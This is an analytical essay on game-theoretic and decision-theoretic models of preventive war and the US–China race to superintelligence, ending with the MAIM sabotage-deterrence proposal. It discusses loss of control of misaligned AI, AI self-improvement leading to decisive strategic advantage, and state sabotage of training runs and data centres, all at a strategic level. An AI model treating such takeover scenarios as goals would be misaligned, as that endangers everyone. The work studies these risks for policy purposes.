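Military staffs compare many plans and recommend the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an option chosen this way turns out worse than estimated on average, even if none of the estimates is biased. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest one is probably highest partly because its error was favourable. In their example, quoted in the reference article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a typical error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

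The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose a staff examines ten plans of attack, each truly worth 40, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest estimate will average about 71, well above the status quo's value of 60, although none of the plans is worth carrying out. With three plans, the highest estimate would average about 57.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before making it. Suppose attacks of this kind are worth 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the staff's errors have a standard deviation of 20. The estimate then gets a weight of

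10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2,

and an estimate of 70 shrinks to 40 + 0.2 × (70 − 40) = 46. That is less than 60, so the state should hold back. There is only about a 6% chance that the plan is truly better than the status quo.

Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism", and a leader who routinely discounts staff papers applies a rough version of it. Businesses face the same problem when they test product changes on randomly chosen users and launch those that do best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the measured effects of the launched changes are often too high. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ widely, so an attack plan that is far better than its alternatives needs less discounting. Smith and Winkler (2007) reaffirmed this result when they corrected some of their original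 figures.

The correction also depends on numbers that a hawkish adviser could dispute. If the staff's errors had a standard deviation of 5, the estimate would shrink only to 64 and the state should attack. It should also attack if it had initially expected such plans to be worth 58. For ordinary wars, a government could base that initial expectation on past cases, but a strike that relies on untested AI-enabled weapons has none, so the expectation is a guess. The curse affects any option chosen for its high estimate, so a government that picks the most promising of ten arms-control proposals should expect some disappointment too.

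### What the rival's choices reveal

Both governments often enter a war confident of doing well, which political scientists call mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that it should not persist between rational leaders, because a rival's willingness to fight is evidence that the rival is strong.

They illustrate this with a game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Taken by itself, a 4 seems good enough for Alice, since it beats three numbers and loses to two. But Bob reasons in the same way and will not play with less than a 4, so the best her 4 can do is tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 is also too weak. That leaves only 6s, which always tie, and the fee makes a tie worse than not playing, so neither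 of them plays, whatever they roll.

Their general proof has the same structure. Across all the situations in which both sides choose to fight and both know it, their chances of winning must add up to one, as must their shares of any settlement. Because fighting causes losses that settling avoids, they can't both do better by fighting. Fey and Ramsay extend the result to some leaders who reason imperfectly, including those who ignore bad news.

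An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect the estimate case. A state thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival can retaliate, and demands that the rival back down. A rival that can retaliate would refuse 90% of the time, and one that can't would refuse 30% of the time. If the rival refuses, the state's estimate of the chance that it can retaliate rises to 50%. The value of attacking then falls from 75 to 50, and an attack that looked worthwhile before the refusal no longer does.

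In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar reply that a government that wants to avoid war has to offer its rival terms at least as good as fighting, whereas someone who doesn't want to bet can simply decline. Fey and Ramsay's model omits this requirement, because either side can always impose a settlement whose terms are already fixed. In one of Slantchev and Tarar's examples, fighting is worth a quarter of the prize to each side, while the settlement gives one side four-fifths and the other a fifth. The second side would rather fight, but it can't, because the first side can impose the settlement.

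They also point out that the evidence is less clear in a crisis, because a weak state may gain concessions by looking ready to fight, whereas only a player with a good roll has any reason to accept the bet. If the weak rival in the calculation above also refused 90% of the time, nothing could be learned from its refusal, and the chance of retaliation would stay at 25%.

In Slantchev and Tarar's preferred model, one state makes a final offer without knowing how strong its rival is. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A strong rival would win 75% of the time, so it accepts no less than 65. A weak rival would win 25% of the time, so it accepts 15. Offering 65 leaves the state with a certain 35. Offering 15 leaves it with 85 if the rival is weak, but leads to war if the rival is strong, which gives the state 15 on average. If the state thinks the two types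 equally likely, the low offer is worth 50 on average, so it rationally makes that offer despite an even chance of war. It makes the high offer only if it thinks the rival is more than 71% likely to be strong. War breaks out exactly when the state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and its rival is in fact strong.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, maintain that mutual optimism still does not explain war. They argue that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

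The two pairs of authors largely agree that the argument from the dice game applies only when both sides have to choose to fight. The victim of a surprise attack makes no such choice, so the argument does not apply to a state considering a surprise first strike. Fey and Ramsay also assume that neither side can gain from surprise. Their reasoning is more useful in a slow confrontation. If a rival knows that its data centres may become targets and keeps building them in the open, it may have defences that the analysts missed, or it may not believe the threat.

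### Unknown odds and feared losses

The explanations so far are compatible with standard expected-utility theory. Two others are not, although they may describe how leaders actually decide.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds, rather than of risk itself. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the unknown mixture can justify this, because if red is less likely than 50%, black must be more likely. In one common model, such people judge each option by the worst odds they consider plausible. Suppose analysts put the chance of retaliation between 10% and 50%. At the midpoint of 30%, attacking is worth 70, which is more than the status quo. At 50% it is worth only 50, which is less than the status quo, so an ambiguity-averse leader holds back.

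This kind of caution leads people to prefer the more familiar option. Leaders who have lived with the same rival for decades may feel that they know the odds of continued peace. But if a new technology makes it harder to judge whether peace will last than how an attack would turn out, the same caution can lead them to attack.

Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. It is part of prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Suppose a leader's reference point is the status quo, valued at 60, and the leader gives losses 2.5 times the weight of gains. An attack with a 75% chance of gaining 40 and a 25% chance of losing 60 then scores (0.75 × 40) − (2.5 × 0.25 × 60) = −7.5. Keeping the status quo scores 0, so the leader does not attack.

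Now suppose the country has recently declined from 80 to 60 and the leader still thinks of 80 as normal. Waiting means accepting a loss of 20, which scores −50. Attacking offers a 75% chance of gaining 20 and a 25% chance of losing 80, which scores 15 − 50 = −35. The leader therefore attacks, even though the possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same as before.

Evidence from individuals is mixed. *Who takes risks?* (1997), a study of daring and caution in foreign policy making, found that, contrary to prospect theory, some people were especially willing to take risks for gains and others were especially unwilling to take them when facing losses. It concluded that leaders' character matters as well as how they frame a conflict. O'Neill's objection about scales is especially serious for prospect theory because the theory depends on attitudes to risk.

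### The value of waiting

Waiting has value because it lets a state keep the option of attacking later, whereas an attack can't be undone. A simple comparison of 75 with 60 leaves out this value, which exists even for a leader who is indifferent to risk and trusts the estimate.

Suppose the state will learn for certain within a year whether its rival can retaliate. If the state waits, there is a 75% chance it learns that the rival can't, in which case the state attacks and gets 100. Otherwise the state keeps the status quo and gets 60. Waiting is therefore worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90, compared with 75 for attacking at once.

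The opportunity may not last, however, because the rival may hide its forces or build new ones during the year. If the chance that the opportunity survives is s, and the status quo is still worth 60 when it doesn't, waiting is worth 60 + 30s. Waiting beats attacking now if s is above 50%. Less reliable intelligence or a risk that the rival attacks during the delay would raise that threshold.

A state that waits for this reason has only postponed its decision, and better intelligence could end its restraint. The argument also assumes that only attacking is irreversible. Game theorists have applied similar reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans, but a rival's success in that race may be irreversible too. If a rival's artificial superintelligence would give it permanent dominance, a state that waits too long also loses its options.

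### Why a bargain may fail

Fearon's main argument is that comparing attack with the status quo leaves out a third option, a negotiated deal. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should normally be a deal that both prefer to fighting. He imagines two states dividing $100, each of which can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better under any division that gives each more than $30. On this view, an estimate that favours attack is a reason to demand better terms. A state that expects 75 from attacking and has 60 now should look for a concession worth 15, and its rival should often be willing to make one.

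One reason rational states might still fight, according to Fearon, is private information. If each side in the example is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, but states have reasons not to share what they know. A weak state gains by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may ruin its plans by revealing them. Sometimes a state can convince the other side only by taking an action that risks war.

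*War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so whether a particular dispute ends in war depends partly on chance.

AI gives states more to hide. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that existing measures of them are imprecise. A secret cyberattack might also have crippled one side before a confrontation without that side knowing. Both sides could therefore go to war expecting to win. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that satellites can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but reveal little about the algorithms running there. Its author thinks well-placed spies could reduce the danger.

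### When the balance of power is shifting

Fearon's other main answer applies even when both states agree about their relative strength. Suppose two states dispute something that yields 1 a year, and each values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, so that holding all of it forever is worth 10. One state is declining. It has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance from next year on. Fighting a war reduces each side's total payoff by 1.

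If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most this year's entire yield of 1. From next year the rival will be strong enough to demand 90% of the yield, because the declining state would then rather accept 0.1 a year than fight. Those later shares are worth 0.9 in total, so waiting is worth at most 1.9 and the declining state attacks.

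Both states would prefer a permanent deal. If the declining state received 55% of the yield every year, it would get 5.5 and its rival 4.5, compared with 5 and 3 from war. But the rival can't commit itself to honour such a deal once it is stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and derives a general condition for preventive attack. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c the declining state's cost of war, and δ the weight on next year's payoff. Then, provided the declining state would still receive something later, it attacks if

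δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In the example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side 0.01.

The declining state attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later. It may do so even if it does not fear a future invasion and neither state has misjudged the other. Fearon notes that the rising state may be able to prevent the attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength.

The post on LessWrong argues that ASI would create an unusually severe commitment problem. Its author thinks a country that developed ASI alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that other countries could no longer constrain it. This estimate is a personal judgment and does not come from a model. If the country did gain such a lead, no outside power could hold it to its earlier promises, even sincere ones. The author suggests remedies including better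 lie detection and an ASI built to refuse to help its owner subdue other countries.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that such fears would lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss ASI as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons. But they think a state might still risk nuclear war if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

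### When uncertainty restrains and when it provokes

Uncertainty makes a state more likely to hold back when the status quo is secure and the doubt is mainly about the result of attacking, but more likely to attack when the doubt is mainly about the status quo and the state expects its chances to get worse.

If the status quo has even odds of staying at 60 or falling to 20, waiting is worth 40 on average. The corrected estimate for the attack was 46, so attacking now is better even for a leader who has fully allowed for the optimizer's curse. It is also better under the other attitudes. The table uses the examples above, and its last column gives the probability of a fall to 20 at which attacking becomes better. Scores are comparable only within a row.

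| Reason for holding back | Attack now | Secure status quo | Even chance of 60 or 20 | Risk of decline that tips the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion (square-root utility) | 7.5 | 7.75 | 6.11 | 8% |
| Optimizer's curse (70 corrected to 46) | 46 | 60 | 40 | 35% |
| Ambiguity aversion (50% chance of retaliation) | 50 | 60 | 40 | 25% |
| Loss aversion (reference point 60) | −7.5 | 0 | −50 | 8% |

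Risk aversion and loss aversion could easily fail to prevent an attack here, because the leader only narrowly preferred peace to begin with and because both attitudes also make a possible decline more frightening. The correction for the optimizer's curse is a more robust reason for restraint, but it applies only if the original estimate was unreliable.

Forecasts of decline can also be unreliable. A staff that studies many possible threats and reports the most alarming one will tend to overstate it, for the same reason that it overstates its best plan of attack. Suppose that waiting in similar situations is worth 55 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the forecast of 40 has a standard error of 20. Combining the two gives an estimate of 52 for waiting, which is above the 46 for attacking, so the state should hold back after all.

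Better intelligence could reverse this. If the forecast's error fell to 5, the corrected value of waiting would be 43 and attacking would again be the better option. The LessWrong post raises a similar worry about transparency between AI rivals. Sharing information about capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war by making it easier to agree on relative strength, but a state that learned how far ahead its rival was might become more willing to attack.

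## Game-theoretic models of the race to superintelligence

Defection here means racing to build ASI. A state that races could lose control of the ASI, and several recent models show how large this risk must be before a state would prefer that nobody race.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of the race to superintelligence in 2016. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Teams give up more safety when they are more hostile to each other, and often when they know more about each other's progress. In that model, a disaster is never worse for a team than seeing its worst enemy win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit, so a disaster can outweigh anything a state might gain by winning.

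### How the danger changes the game

Suppose two states can each build ASI or refrain. If neither builds, both get 0. A builder loses control with probability d, and both states then suffer doom, a loss of D. If the builder keeps control, it gets W and the other state gets L. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the payoffs.

Against a rival that refrains, building is worth (1 − d)W − dD on average. Refraining is therefore better when

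d > W / (W + D).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, a state prefers to refrain only when the probability of doom exceeds 50%. This threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have publicly put the probability of doom at 10% or more.

In this model, a state always does better to build if its rival builds, because refraining wouldn't remove the danger and building gives it an even chance of winning. So if losing is as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when d is below the threshold and an assurance game when d is above it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing only half as bad, there is also a deadlock when d is below about 2.7%, in which both states prefer a race to mutual restraint.

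The payoff from losing, L, does not appear in the threshold, so a state's dread of its rival's victory, however strong, can't by itself turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does make restraint more fragile. Suppose W is 1, D is 9 and d is 20%. If the harm from losing is 1, a state does better to hold back as long as the chance that its rival is racing is below 56%. If the harm is 5, that limit falls to 29%.

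These results assume that the losing system can do no harm. If a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, entering the race adds to the danger even when the rival is already racing. Suppose that D is 9, a loss is as bad as a win is good, a misaligned system from either side causes doom, and the two systems fail independently. A state then does better to refrain even against a racing rival once d passes 11%, which makes the race a harmony game. If a loser's misaligned system causes doom only half the time, the threshold is 22%.

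It is hard to defend any single value for the ratio of D to W. A government that expected the winner to shape the whole future, including the use of resources far beyond Earth, might value winning as much as avoiding doom. An ageing leader might accept a gamble he would otherwise refuse because he hoped ASI would let him live much longer. But a state might also expect to survive a rival's victory and share many of the winner's values. If losing costs nothing in the example above, the critical risk rises to 71%.

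### A pause that still has a winner

Roussel and colleagues model a contest between a leading state and a lagging one. Each chooses to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which removes the risk entirely. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and loss of control costs both states C. (W is now the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.)

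If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ determines how much the lead matters. A state that races while its rival pauses gets the equivalent of an extra lead of 0.15. If the two are otherwise equal and σ is 0.1, racing raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. At σ = 0.2, racing raises it only to 68%.

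For two equal states with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, pausing against a pausing rival is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). A state therefore prefers to pause if C, the harm from losing control, is more than 1.59 times the value of a safe win. Against a racing rival, a state that pauses wins only 18% of the time. It prefers to pause only if C is above 8.86, when avoiding some of the danger is worth more than the extra chance of victory.

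In general, pausing is the better reply to a pausing rival when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))k / (1 − s) − 1,

and to a racing rival when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)k / (1 − s) − 1.

Here s is the chance that a racer keeps control (0.85), B is (1 − s)/σ, and k is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues plot these thresholds but do not list their values, so the values in the table are calculated from the formulas.

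| State | Pauses against a pausing rival if C exceeds | Pauses against a racing rival if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, σ = 0.1, W = 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal rivals, σ = 0.2, W = 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Equal rivals, σ = 0.1, W = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, σ = 0.1, W = 1 | 0 (always pauses) | 1.35 |
| Its lagging rival | 3.56 | 16.38 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". The equal rivals in the first row both race if C is below 1.59 (Preemption) and both pause if it is above 8.86 (Safe Harmony). Between those values, they are in an assurance game (Trust). The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one side is clearly ahead. When C is 2, the leader in the last two rows pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and fears disaster more than defeat. The laggard races because it has little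 chance of winning otherwise.

One tempted state can be enough to start a race, so preemption need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states are tempted. If the leader would pause when the laggard did, but the laggard would keep racing even if the leader paused, both end up racing.

According to Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to cut corners peaks when states are almost level. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues nearly the opposite about the US–China race. It says a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation could bring both countries powerful AI at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. The formulas partly support this. Equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 1.59, whereas the unequal pair needs 3.56 because the laggard requires a higher C to accept a pause. But with σ = 0.1 and W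 = 1, the range of C in which both states race is widest when one has a modest lead, with about a 79% chance of winning.

The model's description of a pause is its weakest part. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, even if both pause, so one of them always gets ASI. What Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium is therefore closer to slow and perfectly safe development. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but it measures how little a lead affects who wins, since raising it only brings each state's chance of winning closer to 50%.

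At a 15% risk, a state in the simpler model above refrains only if doom is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues' threshold is lower, at 1.59, mostly because a state that pauses still has an even chance of a safe win. A true moratorium, in which nobody gets the prize, removes that chance, so states would need some other reason to find it attractive.

The 15% is also a judgment, based on surveys that include one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The model assumes that a state which takes more risk also gains more speed, so raising the figure to 30% makes a race easier to avoid starting but harder to stay out of once a rival is racing. The threshold against a pausing rival falls from 1.59 to 0.58, while the threshold against a racing rival rises from 8.86 to 21.3.

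Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how leaders weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

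### Acceleration over one round or many

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, also assumes that somebody wins, with exactly one of two countries developing AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

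The table shows each country's average payoff, using A = 100, B = 20 and x = 25% as an example.

| Choice | Average payoff | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | (A + B)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 50 |
| Only its rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 50 | 30 |

Acceleration improves a country's prospects in the race by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 here. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 20 and an assurance game if c is more than 20. Abraham and colleagues end their analysis there, but their payoffs also imply a critical risk of 1 − 20/c. With c = 30, a country should accelerate if it thinks its rival is more than 33% likely to do so. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it should hold back only if c is at least 40. When the danger is just large enough to create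 an assurance game, a country should therefore accelerate even if it thinks its rival is unlikely to.

In this model a country can never do better by staying slow while its rival accelerates, because the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Both countries bear that cost even when the slower, more careful one wins. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the danger grew with each country that accelerated. If the second country's acceleration added more than 20 to each country's cost, staying slow would be best whatever the rival did.

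Next, they let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and both countries earn some return from ordinary AI progress. Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps to it. Mutual restraint then lasts if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R₀ − R₁,

where R₀ is each country's return per round from mutual restraint and R₁ is the return from accelerating alone. With p = 90% and c = 30, the left side is about −1.1. So if accelerating earns a country more than 1.1 extra per round, it will accelerate, although the one-round game was an assurance game. Profits from ordinary AI products could thus undermine restraint that fear of AGI would otherwise sustain.

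The outlook is better if the countries can respond to each other. Suppose both hold back, but if either accelerates, both accelerate permanently from the next round. If ordinary returns are the same at either pace, restraint lasts as long as

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With p = 90%, a cost of just over 2 is enough, instead of 20, because a country that breaks the agreement is ahead for only one round, and AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving in that round. If this chance rose above 50%, a cost of 10 would no longer be enough. Abraham and colleagues hold the chance constant, but it would presumably rise as the technology improved.

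In a later RAND model, *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, states first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then decide in each period whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Restraint weakens as AGI comes to seem imminent, because less time remains to punish a cheater and verification becomes a weaker deterrent. At that stage, the only measures that may still deter cheating are those tied to what happens after AGI. Fear of a shared catastrophe discourages some cheating, but stopping a state that simply wants to reach AGI first requires detection.

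In the model, domestic regulation also matters to foreign policy, because a government that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. If each government doubts that the other will open its industry to inspection, both may keep theirs closed, although both would prefer verified restraint. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 do not solve this problem, since neither has any means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes.

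Repeating the game doesn't encourage cooperation in every model. In the first game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), mutual cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Repeating this game makes it less stable, as does adding preemptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. As in the models of racing, shared danger makes restraint possible, though the results aren't directly comparable because defection in Root's first game means sabotage.

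### If the rival will deploy anyway

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) draws a much bleaker conclusion from the same danger, arguing that a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter two states that are already racing.

In his model, the first state to deploy AGI pays an investment cost I. With probability π its system is safe and it gains a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer ruin, D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

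leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, D is 500, I is 10 and π is 80%. Deploying is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, while letting the rival deploy is worth −100, so the state deploys even though it expects to lose. Tan calls this the "suicide region". It covers every value of V between 12.5, above which leading is better than following, and 137.5, above which deploying has a positive expected payoff. If D doubles, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which states race at a loss.

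Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, V is the value of succeeding, and D is the damage from retaliation. A state that waits survives, which he values at 0. It should therefore strike only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With the numbers above, this threshold is 137.5. It rises as nuclear war becomes more destructive and grows without limit as a successful first strike becomes less likely. The formula is the retaliation threshold from deterrence theory, rearranged to show how large the prize must be.

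He gives two reasons why this logic fails for AGI. First, a state with a safe AGI would dominate its rival completely, leaving the rival unable to launch a second strike. Second, a state that waits is not protected from an accident, because its rival's misaligned system would ruin both of them.

The second reason depends on the rival deploying if the first state waits. Tan says openly that he treats the rival's acceleration as given, because he is describing a race already under way. But if the rival might also wait, the two ruin terms no longer cancel. Let q be the chance that it deploys. Waiting then costs q(1 − π)D instead of (1 − π)D, and deploying is worthwhile only if

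V > [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π.

At q = 1 this is Tan's threshold for leading rather than following, and at q = 0 it is the nuclear threshold. In the example, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is less than 30% likely to deploy. If D doubles to 1,000, it should wait even if that chance is as high as 65%. A larger catastrophe therefore deters a state unless its rival is certain to deploy.

Tan's other additions make racing more likely. If a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's, it has another reason to deploy first, worth D times the difference in safety. With D = 500, believing its system is five percentage points safer adds 25 to the value of going first. The states that most fear a catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to race, if each believes its own system is safer.

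Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is to make a state forfeit a deposit if it deploys an uncertified system, so that it suffers a loss its rival does not. But the deposit would have to be 2D to make the state wait as long as the two states' joint interest requires, and Tan admits nobody could pay that. The other is to share the prize. In his example, the follower would have to receive about 48% of it, and the leader would have to keep that promise after winning.

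### How much trust restraint needs

Advocates of racing often say that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that premise but argues that it is a reason not to race. A system powerful enough to overcome a nuclear-armed state would be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Rivals who expected it might go to war to stop it. The few people who controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. A state would have to get past all three dangers to benefit from winning.

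One paper concludes that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In its illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, one side gets 2 and the other gets 0. The paper's payoff table, read in the usual way, gives the 2 to the side that holds back, but the argument works only if the racer gets it. With that correction, a side should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too.

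Katzke and Futerman infer that verification need not be perfect, and that the trust required falls as the gap between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. The trust required also depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back, even though mutual restraint would still be worth 10 and mutual racing 1.

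One of their examples shows how high the trust requirement can be. Suppose the United States is close to building ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States refrains, which it regards as equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It would refrain only if it were more than 90% confident that China would refrain too.

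Other dangers of racing could change this answer. If racing brought a separate 15% chance of a war that destroyed the state, the total risk would be 23.5%, and refraining would be safer. A different view of defeat could also change the answer. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. A government with his priorities would not treat domination and extinction as equal, and would need much less trust in its rival before refraining.

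The argument is strongest against people who believe ASI would give a decisive military advantage. A state that expects ASI to spread gradually through the economy has less reason to race, but also less reason to fear the three dangers. The argument assumes that governments seek security rather than supremacy, and that they understand what ASI would mean. A government that wants to dominate its rivals, or thinks the danger is exaggerated, may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

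Babic and Wong (2026), writing in *Fortune*, also call global AI competition a stag hunt. In their account, the stag is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as one country escalating because it overestimates the threat from the other. The United States and China might well play an assurance game over accidents and a prisoner's dilemma over who builds ASI first.

### Which assumption decides the result

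The models mostly agree about what a state should do for given payoffs. They differ over what it gets if it doesn't race.

| Model | What mutual restraint brings | When restraint beats racing alone | Best reply to a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model of building or refraining | No ASI | The probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D) | Race, unless a loser's AI is also dangerous enough |
| Roussel and colleagues | Equal chances of a safe win | C exceeds 1.59 (equal rivals, σ = 0.1) | Race, unless C exceeds 8.86 |
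| Abraham and colleagues | Equal chances of AGI without the added danger | c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B) | Race |
| Tan | Not included, because the rival is going to deploy | Never tested | Deploy, if V exceeds I/π |
| Katzke and Futerman | Security for both | Always, given their assumptions | Race |

A state does better under mutual restraint than by racing alone when the danger its racing would expose it to outweighs its better chance of winning. If its rival is willing to wait, the state creates that danger by racing. If the rival will race regardless, the danger already exists, and the state adds to it by racing only if a second project makes disaster more likely. Katzke and Futerman start from fears similar to Tan's but reach the opposite conclusion, mainly because they make the opposite assumption about whether the rival might hold back.

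Above the risk threshold, a state is in the preference case, because it would refrain even if its rival could neither retaliate nor catch up. But it is rejecting a gamble and might still accept a guaranteed safe victory, so its restraint may end when the technology seems safer. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a fall in the estimated risk from 12% to 8% turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Research that makes ASI safer, or only makes it seem safer to a government, could restart the race.

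The more optimistic government also has more influence on the outcome. Suppose the true risk is 12%, but each of two governments independently has a 30% chance of estimating it below 10%. The chance that at least one of them will want to race is then 51%, and the other may follow. A government could guard against its own optimism by giving weight to outside estimates. If its laboratories put the risk at 8%, which favours racing, and outside experts put it at 16%, the average is 12%, so the government would hold back.

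## Expert assessments: can the threat of sabotage deter an AI project?

Most models of the race give each state two choices, to build ASI or to refrain. A state that fears it is losing could also sabotage the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) builds a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on that possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

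In their account, one state defects by making a bid for dominance, an all-out race to ASI, and its rivals respond with sabotage. No known case has tested whether the prospect of sabotage would deter such a bid. The evidence consists of specialists' arguments and a few probabilities that one of them has published.

### How MAIM is meant to work

Suppose the United States is close to building ASI and China is not. China is in danger if the Americans lose control of it, and also if they keep control, because they could then develop weapons that China could not resist. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China would not wait to find out which would happen. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that no great power would trust a rival's promise to use ASI peacefully. They expect a dangerous gap to open through an "intelligence recursion", in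 which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and a small lead quickly becomes a large one.

A rival could start by spying on the project, then secretly spoil its training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model), then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, then bomb them or their power supply, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the leader a chance to stop. A leader that foresees this should conclude that its bid would probably fail, and so not make one.

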